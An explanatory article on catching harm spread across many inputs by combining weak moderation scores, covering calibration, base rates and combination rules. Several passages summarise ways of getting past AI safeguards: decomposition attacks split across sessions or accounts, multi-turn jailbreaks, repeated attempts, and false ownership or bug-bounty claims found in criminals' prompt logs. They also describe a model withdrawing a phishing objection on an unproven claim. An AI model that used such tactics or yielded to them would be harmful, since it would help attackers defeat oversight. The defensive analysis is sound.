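# Combining weak warning signs in content moderation to catch harm that is spread across many inputs

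## What is compound risk, and how does a moderation system reach a decision?

Content moderation means finding material that breaks an online service's rules and removing it, hiding it or sending it to a human reviewer. Social platforms moderate posts, comments and accounts, while companies that run AI models moderate users' requests and the models' answers. There is too much material for people to read, so automated detectors check most of it, usually one item at a time. Compound risk is risk that is low in each part alone but high in the parts together. It may come from a picture and its caption, the messages in a long conversation or the activity of many accounts. A detector that checks the parts separately can miss this risk even when it scores each part correctly.

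### Three scores below the threshold

Suppose a member of a neighbourhood forum gets a message from an account opened last week. The sender admires the photographs of her garden, mentions the street she lives on and asks when she is usually at home. The sender could well be a neighbour who likes the garden and wants to see it. The forum runs three detectors on the message, which return scores of 0.30 for harassment, 0.35 for exposure of personal data and 0.40 for threats. Because the forum acts only when a score reaches 0.70, it takes no action and makes no further use of the scores.

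A *signal* is any observation that makes harm more or less likely, such as a detector's output or the age of an account. A *score* is the number a detector assigns to what it examines, usually from 0 to 1, and the *threshold* is the score at or above which the system acts. The forum therefore has several *sub-threshold signals*, each too weak to trigger action alone. A *combination rule* would be a formula or model that turned them into one number. Whether a sound rule would stop this message depends on how far the three detectors react to the same words, which is covered in the section on combining scores about one item.

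Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report a trial on the neighbourhood platform Nextdoor with the same threshold. Software scored new posts and comments with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and hid anything at 0.70 or above from the newsfeeds of 50,000 users. Anything lower stayed where it was. (Perspective itself will close after 31 December 2026, according to the Perspective API site.)

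*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2025 labels of Bluesky, a social network with public moderation records. Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier, which returns scores for about a hundred visual categories. A rule engine then compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm. A post that scores 0.89 for sexual activity gets the same treatment as one that scores 0.10. The auditors searched for harmful image posts that the pipeline had missed and found 36. In 22 of them, a category that the rules use had scored between 0.55 and its threshold. The other 14 had scores of 0.80 or more in categories that no rule uses. The search covered only posts resembling ones that Bluesky had already labelled, so these proportions do not describe ordinary traffic, but the results show that a deployed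 system can compute weak signals of real harm and then discard them.

The threshold is a policy choice. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation model that scores content from 0 to 100, with thresholds of 20 for a strict service, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. A reply that scores 50 passes only on the loose service. The response to a flag also varies. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide mentions filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or intervening with the account. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, software on Facebook and Instagram removes most violating posts automatically and sends other suspected cases to review teams.

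### Counting the mistakes

Take 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful before anyone considers the evidence, is 1%. A detector with some fixed threshold sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, here 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a 1% false positive rate fills more than half of the review queue with harmless messages.

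In the Bluesky audit, annotators judged 27 of 1,000 randomly sampled posts harmful, a base rate of 2.7%. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%, and none of the 973 harmless posts. In a separate sample of 1,000 labelled posts, the annotators agreed with the labels 83.7% of the time, which is the precision. Because the recall estimate rests on only 27 posts, the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 41%. Thresholds explain only part of the low recall, since 17 of the 27 posts belonged to categories that Bluesky's moderators label by hand, largely after user reports, and none of those 17 had a label.

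Lowering a threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and does the same to the false positive rate. How to trade one against the other depends on what each mistake costs. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as moderators, uses this sum:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + base rate × λ × miss rate

The miss rate is 1 minus recall, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the detector in the table, false alarms add 0.0099 to the total. Misses add 0.002 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.02 if a miss is ten times worse. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, the model with the lowest total changed with both the base rate and λ, so an operator must specify both before calling any detector the best.

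Staff time sets a harder limit. An *alert budget* is the number of false alarms a review team can handle in a given time. A team that can handle 50 a day cannot run the detector above on 10,000 messages a day. *CST* (2026), a paper on sorting web discussions by risk, cites earlier research which found that Reddit's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020.

### What a score of 0.40 means

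A score of 0.40 means a 40% chance of harm only if the detector has good *calibration*, meaning that about 40% of the items it scores at 0.40 turn out to be harmful. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for one guard, a model that classifies other content as safe or unsafe, and 1.5% after a simple rescaling. Another guard, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1. Such a detector provides hardly any sub-threshold signals, because its scores can't distinguish a borderline item from a plainly innocent one.

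Ding and colleagues use "calibrated" differently. Their score measures severity, so a 40 marks the border between low and moderate harm, not a 40% chance. Before anyone adds the forum's 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 together, someone has to check that they measure the same kind of thing.

*Odds* make it easier to follow how evidence changes a probability. They are the ratio of harmful to harmless cases, so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is how many times more probable the signal is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. In the table above, a flag appears on 80% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 80. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 80 gives odds of 80 to 99, which is the same 45% precision as before.

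Suppose a weak signal, such as an account being less than two weeks old, is present for 30% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so it raises the odds of harm from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, a probability of just under 3%. That is too low to justify removing a message, but the signal has still tripled the odds, and a system that only compares single scores with a threshold doesn't use that information.

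### Four ways to spread harm

Every score also depends on the *unit of judgement*, which is the material a detector assesses together: a message, an image with its caption, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts. *CST* gives the example of the reply "I agree.", which may endorse an exclusionary remark or support someone who objects to it. The Bluesky audit provides a rough measure of the problem. Its annotators read each post without its thread and agreed with Bluesky's labels on 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies. Singh and colleagues suspect that missing context explains the gap, though the labels people dispute most, such as "rude", are also applied mainly to replies.

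A system can miss harm that its unit of judgement doesn't capture at four levels. Within one item, the harm may be spread across several risk categories or detectors. The garden message, for example, is slightly intrusive, slightly revealing and slightly menacing, but each detector measures only its own category.

Harm may also come from the combination of an image and its text. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) repeats a well-known example in which a compliment on how someone smells becomes an insult beside a photograph of a skunk, though neither is hateful alone. The Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 benchmark, pairs hateful memes with harmless versions in which only the picture or only the text has changed. The harmless versions are *matched benign cases*, which are harmless cases chosen to resemble harmful ones in topic, length or the help requested. They expose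 detectors that react to the image or the text alone.

Over the turns of a conversation, a user might ask an AI assistant for one harmless fact about a private person, then another, until the answers together identify her. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this aggregation leakage. They distinguish it from four other patterns:

- A user splits a forbidden task into acceptable questions.
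- Repeated reframing wears down the model's refusals.
- The topic drifts by small steps from an innocent purpose to a harmful one.
- Misleading text planted early in the conversation distorts later answers.

A *stateless detector*, which decides from the current input alone, has no access to any such pattern. A *stateful detector* also uses earlier inputs.

A moderation system can also combine warning signs across sessions and accounts. For example, thirty new accounts might each post a mild and nearly identical complaint about one game writer on the same evening. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of hostility among players of romance games, proposes watching for similar wording within six hours, an unusual share of accounts less than 30 days old, and posts concentrated on one target. Two of these signs together would prompt faster human review. They are candidate signals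 drawn from 191 clusters of possible coordination, and their thresholds still need to be calibrated for each community.

On AI services, the corresponding tactic is the *decomposition attack*, in which someone asks for forbidden help in parts that each look acceptable. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a stateful monitor that reads across separate conversations, and found that decomposition attacks could still often get past it. Any such monitor needs *linkage*, evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same actor.

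### The definition, and harm that escapes it

Mishra and colleagues put the idea in formal terms for conversations. Take turns t₁ to tₙ, each a user's message and the model's reply. Let y be 1 if the conversation as a whole breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. Let g be a score computed from one turn alone, with threshold τ, and G a score that may also use the earlier turns, with its own threshold θ. Risk has accumulated if three conditions hold:

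1. y = 1, so the whole is harmful.
2. max g(tᵢ) < τ, so every part scores below the single-input threshold.
3. There is some G with max G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ, so a function of the accumulated history reaches its own threshold.

The same conditions fit the other levels once pictures, detector outputs or accounts take the place of turns.

Under condition 2, whether a case counts as compound risk depends on the detector. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a conversation of four turns that each score 0.5 against a threshold of 0.7. No single turn reaches the threshold, and neither does the average, which is also 0.5. Corll's rule, explained in the section on conversations, scores the conversation 0.95. If the single-turn threshold were 0.5, the first turn would trigger action and the case would not be compound risk.

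Condition 3 makes a case detectable, but it is too weak on its own, since a function that returns 1 for every conversation satisfies it. It becomes useful if we also require G to stay below θ for nearly all harmless histories.

Harm can then satisfy conditions 1 and 2 and fail condition 3. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* by comparing two hypothetical worlds in which three accounts ask an AI service for individually harmless pieces A, B and C. In one world, a single person owns all three accounts and assembles the pieces elsewhere, while in the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet. The requests, their order and all the account data available to the service are identical, so every function of that record returns the same value in both worlds. The service can therefore only block the requests in both worlds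 or allow them in both. It would need information from outside the record, such as verified identities, to tell the two worlds apart.

### Compound risk and cumulative harm

Cumulative harm can occur when four hundred people each post one mild joke about the same awkward television interview. Every joke is lawful and nobody planned the total, but the person interviewed has to live with all of them. Baghdasaryan (2025), in *Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law*, describes harms that grow through repetition, clustering and algorithmic amplification, often with no single actor directly responsible. As an example of a response, she cites TikTok's 2021 announcement that it would test ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos, such as those on dieting or sadness, that may be fine individually but troubling in clusters.

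The parts of a compound risk belong to one harmful message, plan or campaign, which a moderator can discover. A moderator who read all four hundred jokes side by side would find no such connection. The remedy for the jokes is mostly to change how the platform ranks and repeats content, and better detection of offenders would do little. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) extends the concern to AI assistants. It describes a hypothetical assistant whose replies are each acceptable but, over many sessions, keep confirming a user's belief that other people cannot be trusted. The paper presents this as a scenario to investigate and does not claim that it happens in every system.

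The border between cumulative and compound harm is not sharp. Baghdasaryan counts ongoing harassment as cumulative, though some harassment has an organiser. The formal conditions also do not include intention, so if a platform banned all pile-ons, coordinated or not, some cumulative harm would count as compound.

### Older uses of weak evidence

Adding up weak evidence is an old technique in neighbouring fields. Spam filters have long combined the small likelihood ratios of many words, few of which would be enough alone to mark an email as spam. In computer security, Corll points to cumulative-sum tests, which add up small deviations from normal behaviour until the total sets off an alarm, and to Splunk's risk-based alerting, where each anomaly adds to a running score. People who publish databases face a related problem, because a postcode, a date of birth and a sex each fit many people but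 together may fit only one. Mishra and colleagues trace their work partly to privacy research such as k-anonymity, which requires every published record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others.

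## Why does a detector that judges each input alone miss harm that is spread out?

A detector that judges each input alone can miss spread-out harm for three reasons. First, it may give every input a slightly raised score, but the system turns each score into a "no" and discards it. Second, each input may be harmless by itself, with the harm arising only when someone combines them. Third, many innocent people may send exactly the same input. All three involve a lack of context, but they need different remedies. Storing the scores preserves the evidence lost in the first case, but doesn't help in the second, where each input deserves its low score. In the third, even a record of the whole conversation can't distinguish a harmful user from an innocent one who behaves the same way.

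### A yes-or-no verdict discards evidence

Suppose that one user in 1,000 on some service means harm, and that a particular user sends ten messages, each containing a weak signal with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds of harm start at 1 to 999. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, each one doubles the odds:

| Messages so far | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
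| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 256 to 999 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 51% |

A detector that judges each message alone calculates a probability of 0.2% for each of the ten messages, so the system never acts. Multiplying the ratios from all ten messages would bring the probability to 51%, which is high enough to justify human review.

To catch harm that is spread out, a system has to keep each message's score, because remembering only the verdicts would not help. In the table of 10,000 messages in the previous section, the detector left 20% of harmful messages and 99% of harmless ones unflagged, so an unflagged message has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. A system that kept only such verdicts would count all ten messages as evidence of innocence, even though each one contained a weak sign of harm.

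The example overstates the benefit of combining signals because it assumes they are independent, which is rarely true of real messages. Independence here means that, within the group of harmful users and within the group of harmless users, a signal in one message does not make a signal in the next more likely. But if a novelist is working on a murder plot, the same vocabulary triggers the signal every time, so ten signals give little more evidence of harm than one.

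Seeing the signal in all ten messages is also unusual. Suppose it appears in 40% of harmful users' messages and 20% of harmless users' messages. A message with the signal then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a message without it has a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. A harmful user would typically show the signal in about four messages out of ten, for a combined ratio of 2⁴ × 0.75⁶, or about 2.8. That raises the probability that the user is harmful from 0.1% to only about 0.3%, so identifying a typical harmful user from evidence this weak takes far more than ten messages.

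### Harm that exists only in the combination

Sometimes inputs scored separately give no evidence of harm, so combining their scores gives none either. Suppose question A appears in 5% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and so does question B. Each question then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the two ratios gives 1 again. But suppose also that harmful users always ask both questions or neither, while harmless users ask each one independently of the other. The pair then appears in 5% of harmful conversations and 0.25% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. Only a detector that examines the two questions together can use that evidence. The same thing happens with some pictures and their captions, which have their own section.

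Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, described how filters on AI models can miss harm that is spread out. A forbidden text, such as a malicious program, can consist of pieces that are each permissible. Someone who knows how the pieces fit together can obtain them in unrelated conversations and assemble them elsewhere. The filter makes no mistake, because every output it passes is permissible.

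The argument holds only if the user knows how the pieces fit together. Someone who couldn't recognise the ordinary functions inside a malicious program would not know what to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a user might learn the structure from the model itself. The user would then need less prior knowledge, but a filter would have one more request to examine.

### How much can harmless answers give away?

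Glukhov and a partly different team later tried to measure the effect. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define how much forbidden information an exchange gives to an attacker:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after ÷ p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the attacker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but its leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea which answer is right.

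Now suppose a service can guarantee that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whatever the attacker already believes. The paper proves a limit for k answers:

total leakage ≤ k × ε + D

D accounts for dependence between the answers, and it is zero if, for instance, the model's answers are deterministic. With ε at 0.1 and D at zero, twenty answers can leak up to 2, about as much as the move from 10% to 90%. This is an upper bound, and most sets of twenty innocent questions reveal nothing dangerous. Under the theorem, a safety limit on each answer guarantees only a much looser limit on the total.

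A service could respond by making ε very small, but its users would then get fewer real answers. One mechanism in the paper returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise, where t is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing possible answer. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 0.5 and the service tolerates a total of 0.5 over ten answers. Then ε is 0.05 and t is 0.1, so wherever the service applies the mechanism, nine in ten replies are empty on average, whether the user is a chemistry student or an attacker.

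Glukhov and colleagues also ran an experiment with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a guard model classed as unsafe. The same guard filtered everything going into and out of a larger model. Two small models then queried the larger one for the answers, either by splitting each question into innocent-looking parts or by rewording it until the larger model answered. Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, though one of the differences, on chemistry, was small enough to be chance. With one small model and the biology questions, the average leakage was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for rewording. Splitting also set off the guard less often, at most 0.34 times per attack on average, although a typical attack took six exchanges. The models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison isolates the weakness well because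 the guard classed each whole question as unsafe and still passed most of its parts.

The theory's assumptions limit how well it applies to a real service. It takes the worst case over every possible attacker and every set of questions, which nobody can compute for a real model, so no operator can calculate ε for its own service. It also requires someone to define the forbidden answers in advance. The experiment compares the attacker with a small model working alone, not with a person who has a textbook and a search engine, so it may overstate what the larger model adds.

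The most important assumption here is that the attacker can use separate conversations and the defence has no record of the earlier ones. A service that recognised its users could give each of them a leakage budget without changing the answers everyone else gets. On this reading, the composition theorem describes the loss that comes from having no memory. Memory wouldn't remove all of that loss, though, because a chemistry student who happened to ask the attacker's ten questions would use up the same budget.

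### The same request from different people

Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI service how to open a common type of lock without its key. Most have locked themselves out, some are hobbyists or apprentice locksmiths, and five are burglars. If they all type the same sentence, a detector that examines only that sentence gives all of them the same score, however well it is trained. Blocking the question would stop five burglars and turn away 995 other people, a precision of 0.5%.

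Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject usually differ at least slightly. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether detectors pick up the difference, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a request. Schwarz trained one probe for each of five models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. He then applied the probes, unchanged, to 450 matched pairs of requests in four sets. The two requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation.

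On broad test data the probes were almost perfect. If one picks a harmful and a harmless request at random, the probability that the harmful one scores higher was between 0.996 and 0.999. On the main set of 70 matched pairs it fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The decisions were much worse than the rankings:

| Test on the 70 matched pairs | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original probes, five models | 94–100% | 69–99% |
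| Other types of classifier, same training data | 20–67% | 0–21% |

For one model, the probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. A flag from that probe has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 69, so it gives a reviewer almost no evidence that a request is harmful. The same probe had raised no false alarms on 250 harmless requests from a standard benchmark, so an operator who relied on that benchmark would not have expected this problem.

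The detector fails partly because it discards evidence. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than its partner 83% to 93% of the time, so the scores contained information. But the scores of different pairs overlapped, and no single threshold worked for all of them. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate stayed between 23% and 33%.

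The study supports the argument about identical requests only in part. Schwarz labelled each request by what it asked for, not by what its sender privately wanted, so the text contained the information needed to classify it. When he trained new classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models, the average error dropped to between 4% and 11%. Much of the original failure therefore came from training the probes on examples that taught them to recognise dangerous subjects instead of dangerous requests. The pairs may also be easier to tell apart than real traffic, since language models drafted them and a classifier that only counted words did well after training on matched examples. Only three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for the effect, and the other two gave mixed results.

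Better examples stop helping when harmful and harmless posts differ only in the sender's intention. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) point out in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* that many platform rules on abuse depend on intention, a mental state made up of beliefs, desires and values. A detector has only the words and perhaps some of their context. Instagram's rules, for example, may allow someone to repost hate speech in order to condemn it, even though the offending words are unchanged, and they ask the person to make that purpose clear.

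Researchers have been slow to collect the missing information. Of 42 papers on abuse datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators and 15 gave annotators any context. Only three did both and also asked who the target was. Among 168 papers on detection methods, 16 used information about the user.

Text can give some evidence of intent. Courts and moderators infer intentions from what people say and do, and a long run of messages to one target is good evidence of hostility. Some rules avoid the problem by prohibiting an outcome whatever the motive. Intent is hardest to infer from short texts and on AI services, where a request for knowledge has many ordinary uses. One of Wang and colleagues' proposals is that platforms ask people about their purpose before they post. Honest answers may be useful evidence, but a service that acts on the answers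 also gives dishonest people a reason to lie.

### What criminals' prompt logs contain

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, published evidence in August 2026 that such lies work. Its researchers collected prompt logs and related files that AI coding assistants had left on criminals' machines. The AI models' safeguards had given little protection. One of the most common methods of getting past them was to claim to own the target systems, and another was to describe the work as a security competition or a paid search for bugs. Talos found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks.

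These claims rely on the same ambiguity as the question about locks. Security professionals make the same requests for good reasons, and the models could not check who was asking. In one case, a model objected that a bulk-mail scheme resembled phishing, then withdrew the objection when the operator said, without proof, that the recipients were his own users. The model reached the wrong answer even though it had access to the earlier conversation.

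Talos also found people splitting risky work across sessions and files, and judged this effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* features this method in its headline, whereas Talos lists it as one of several. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some people opened a new session partway through a task to get round a restriction. A detector that keeps its history only until the conversation ends would then have no record of the earlier part of the task.

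The logs are evidence that criminals do these things, but they are a poor guide to how often. Axios reports that the criminals had exposed the files online by mistake, so the collection probably leaves out more careful criminals, who may split their work more thoroughly. The logs do offer some support for the condition in the argument about assembled pieces, because knowing what to ask for and what to do with the answers still made a large difference. Novices ended up with programs that technically worked but did little, while skilled users built far more capable systems.

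### When one part gives the harm away

A detector without memory can catch much of the harm that arrives over several turns. In many multi-turn attacks, the user leads up gradually to an answer that is itself plainly forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that if an attack succeeds only when the model produces a forbidden output, a filter on outputs can stop it by recognising that one answer, however innocent the earlier turns were.

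Payments are an even clearer case, because the harmful step is an action that a program can check. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI agent to send money where it should not. He replayed them against 14 models, with and without a program that compared each transfer with a written policy before it went through. At the three policy levels that permitted some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials, and the models with the check made none in 69,297. Checking the recipient requires no information about the conversation, though some of the policies also had a daily spending limit, which requires a running total. Uchibeke works for the company that develops the check. The result covers one simulated bank and is not evidence about harm that a program can't define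 as exactly.

In the same replays, Uchibeke tested how much the conversation mattered by sending each attack once as the final message alone and once with all the attacker's earlier messages. The history greatly helped one group of attacks, which were built around forged receipts, but made little difference to most others. At one policy level, the 103 attempts in that group accounted for 111 of the 113 forbidden transfers that occurred with the full history, counted across models. An average over all the attacks would have wrongly suggested that long conversations help attacks in general.

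Some of what looks like skilful persuasion is also just persistence. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* is the clearest demonstration, because it involved no persuasion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which researchers put 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times each, with no special wording. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers varied, and for about 42% of the requests at least one of the 100 answers was harmful. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

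1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts may not follow the formula. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns that success accumulates at different rates for near-copies of one request, independent variations, and attempts that adapt to earlier refusals. It also advises against merging results for single attempts, repeated attempts and multi-turn conversations, because they measure different things.

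Persistence also complicates comparisons between multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured success of such attacks depends heavily on how many turns and retries the tester allows. This does not show that retries explain most of the success, and when attacks had equal limits on turns and retries, the way an attack composed its messages made the largest difference. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), testing over several turns beat single-turn testing only for some tasks and models, but it always uncovered additional failures in the later turns.

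An operator should therefore find out which kind of failure it has before it adopts a detector with a long memory. An output filter and a limit on attempts can prevent most of the harm from plain repetition. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a forbidden answer and the filter catches 90% of those answers. If the filter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 63% to about 10%. Stopping the user after ten attempts lowers it to about 1% and requires the service to store only one number per user.

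To combine weak evidence, a system needs to store only slightly more, a running score for each conversation or account, though deciding how fast that score should fade is harder. Catching harm assembled from innocent pieces is more demanding, because the system must store the pieces or a good summary of them and connect those that arrive in different sessions. The stateful monitor in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* still missed many such attacks. Keeping a longer history for each account doesn't help if the pieces come through accounts that the service can't connect.

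Memory helps with the question about locks only if the burglars behave differently at some other point, perhaps by asking next about a particular address. If they don't, the service needs information that no message contains, such as proof that the person is a locksmith. Without that information, it has to decide how much to tell everyone who asks.

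## How can several weak scores about one item be combined?

The neighbourhood forum has three scores for the message about the garden, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and its threshold for acting is 0.70. Standard rules for combining these scores give results from 0.008% to 99.9%. The right rule depends on what the scores estimate, how common harm is on the forum and how much the detectors react to the same words.

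In the table, s is a detector's score, n is the number of detectors and w is a weight. Σ means adding over all the detectors, and Π means multiplying over them.

| Rule | Formula | Result for 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | highest s | 0.40 |
| k of n fire | number of scores at or above a cutoff | 0 of 3 at 0.70; 2 of 3 at 0.35 |
| Mean | Σs ÷ n | 0.35 |
| Capped weighted sum | min(1, Σws) | 1.00 if each w is 1; 0.525 if each is 0.5 |
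| Noisy-OR | 1 − Π(1 − s) | 0.73 |
| Sum of log likelihood ratios | log prior odds + Σ log(likelihood ratio) | 99.9% at a 1% base rate; 13% at 50% |
| Chair-Varshney | the same sum, with ratios from each detector's error rates | 0.008% at a 1% base rate |
| Fisher's method | −2 Σ ln p | combined p-value of 0.016 |
| Trained second-level model | log odds = b + Σ w × log(s ÷ (1 − s)) | about 80% if b is 2.3 and each w is 0.5 |

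The last three results need extra assumptions about the detectors, which appear below with each rule.

### Three harms, or three opinions about one

Acting when any detector fires is the same as comparing the highest score with the threshold. The rule works if one detector can recognise the harm on its own. It fails on the garden message because it uses only the highest score, 0.40, and ignores the two lower ones.

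The mean has a different fault, which is that low scores from irrelevant detectors dilute a high score from the relevant one. A message containing an open threat might score 0.95 for threats and 0.05 for each of the other categories, which gives a mean of 0.35, the same as the garden message. Averaging suits repeated measurements of one quantity, such as one classifier's scores for three translations of a message, rather than scores from detectors that look for different things.

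Suppose the forum's scores are calibrated probabilities of three different harms. The probability that the message contains at least one of them is then at least 0.40, the largest of the three, and at most their sum, which is 1.05 and so sets no limit below 1. The maximum is correct if the less likely harms occur only when the most likely one does, and a sum with weights of 1 is correct if no two harms ever occur together. With other weights, the sum is just a points system, and its cap gives totals of 1.05 and 3 the same score.

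Noisy-OR gives the probability that at least one harm is present, assuming the harms occur independently. It multiplies the chances that each harm is absent, 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.273, and subtracts the result from 1 to get 0.727, which is barely enough for the forum to act. However, many small scores can combine into a high one. If a classifier has 29 categories and gives an ordinary message 0.05 in each, noisy-OR returns 0.77.

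The scores could also be three opinions on a single question, whether the message is harmful at all. In that case each score should change the odds of harm. A calibrated score already includes the base rate, so the system has to divide it out:

likelihood ratio = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)]

At a base rate of 1%, the three scores have likelihood ratios of about 42, 53 and 66. Multiplying them by the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of about 1,508 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. Systems usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same answer and avoids extremely large or small numbers. The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, as it did for the ten messages in the previous section.

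The garden message fits neither description neatly. Its three detectors measure different categories, which suggests noisy-OR. But the likely harm is that someone is finding out where a woman lives and when she is home, and none of the detectors measures that directly. To use likelihood ratios, the forum would first have to recalibrate each detector to the broader question of whether a message is harmful in any way. For example, it would count how many past messages that scored 0.35 for personal data turned out to be harmful.

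### How the same score can be evidence for or against harm

If half of all messages were harmful, the same three scores would have likelihood ratios of 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67. Each would be evidence that the message was harmless, and together they would lower the probability of harm from 50% to 13%. A calibrated score is evidence of harm only if it is higher than the base rate. If a detector picks out a group of messages of which 40% are harmful, that group is riskier than average when the base rate is 1% but safer than average when it is 50%. At a base rate of 20%, the three scores combine to a 71% probability of harm, barely enough for the forum to act.

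This calculation must use the base rate of the data on which the detector was calibrated. In many training sets, about half the examples are harmful. A score of 0.40 from a detector calibrated on such data has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, wherever the operator uses it. On a forum where 1% of messages are harmful, three scores of this kind would reduce the probability of harm to about 0.16%. An operator who mistook the same scores for probabilities on its own traffic would calculate 99.9%.

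Calibration starts with a sample of human-labelled cases that the detector did not train on. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from the raw score to the observed share of harmful cases. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. It is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more data.

Guard models' scores are often miscalibrated, and multiplying likelihood ratios compounds small errors in the scores. *Safety-Flag* measured an average calibration error of 0.13 for four dedicated guards on tests with no documented overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for general-purpose models. If each of the forum's scores is too high by 0.13 and the base rate is 10%, the combined probability should be 63%, but the uncorrected scores give 93%.

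Calibration can also fail when the traffic changes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a language model as a detector of prompt injection, instructions planted in text that an AI system will read. With a threshold set on one kind of injection, the detector missed 31% of that kind and 80.5% of another. It could still rank the second kind above harmless text, but all its scores fell within a narrower range, so the old threshold no longer separated the two well.

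Fisher's method needs no base rate and no harmful examples. It works with p-values, where each p is the share of known harmless messages that score at least as high as the new one. Suppose these shares are 10%, 8% and 5% for the garden message. Their product P is 0.0004, and the sum −2 Σ ln p is 15.6. If the three detectors are independent, the chance that a harmless message produces a sum this large is

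P × (1 + L + L² ÷ 2), where L = −ln P

or about 0.016. None of the three scores was rarer than 1 in 20, but the combination is rarer than 1 in 60. The result is not a 98.4% probability of harm. In the earlier example with 9,900 harmless messages, about 156 of them would look at least this unusual. The method also treats all unusual messages as suspicious, so a harmless message in a rare dialect could get a low p-value from several detectors at once.

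### Severity scores and separate thresholds

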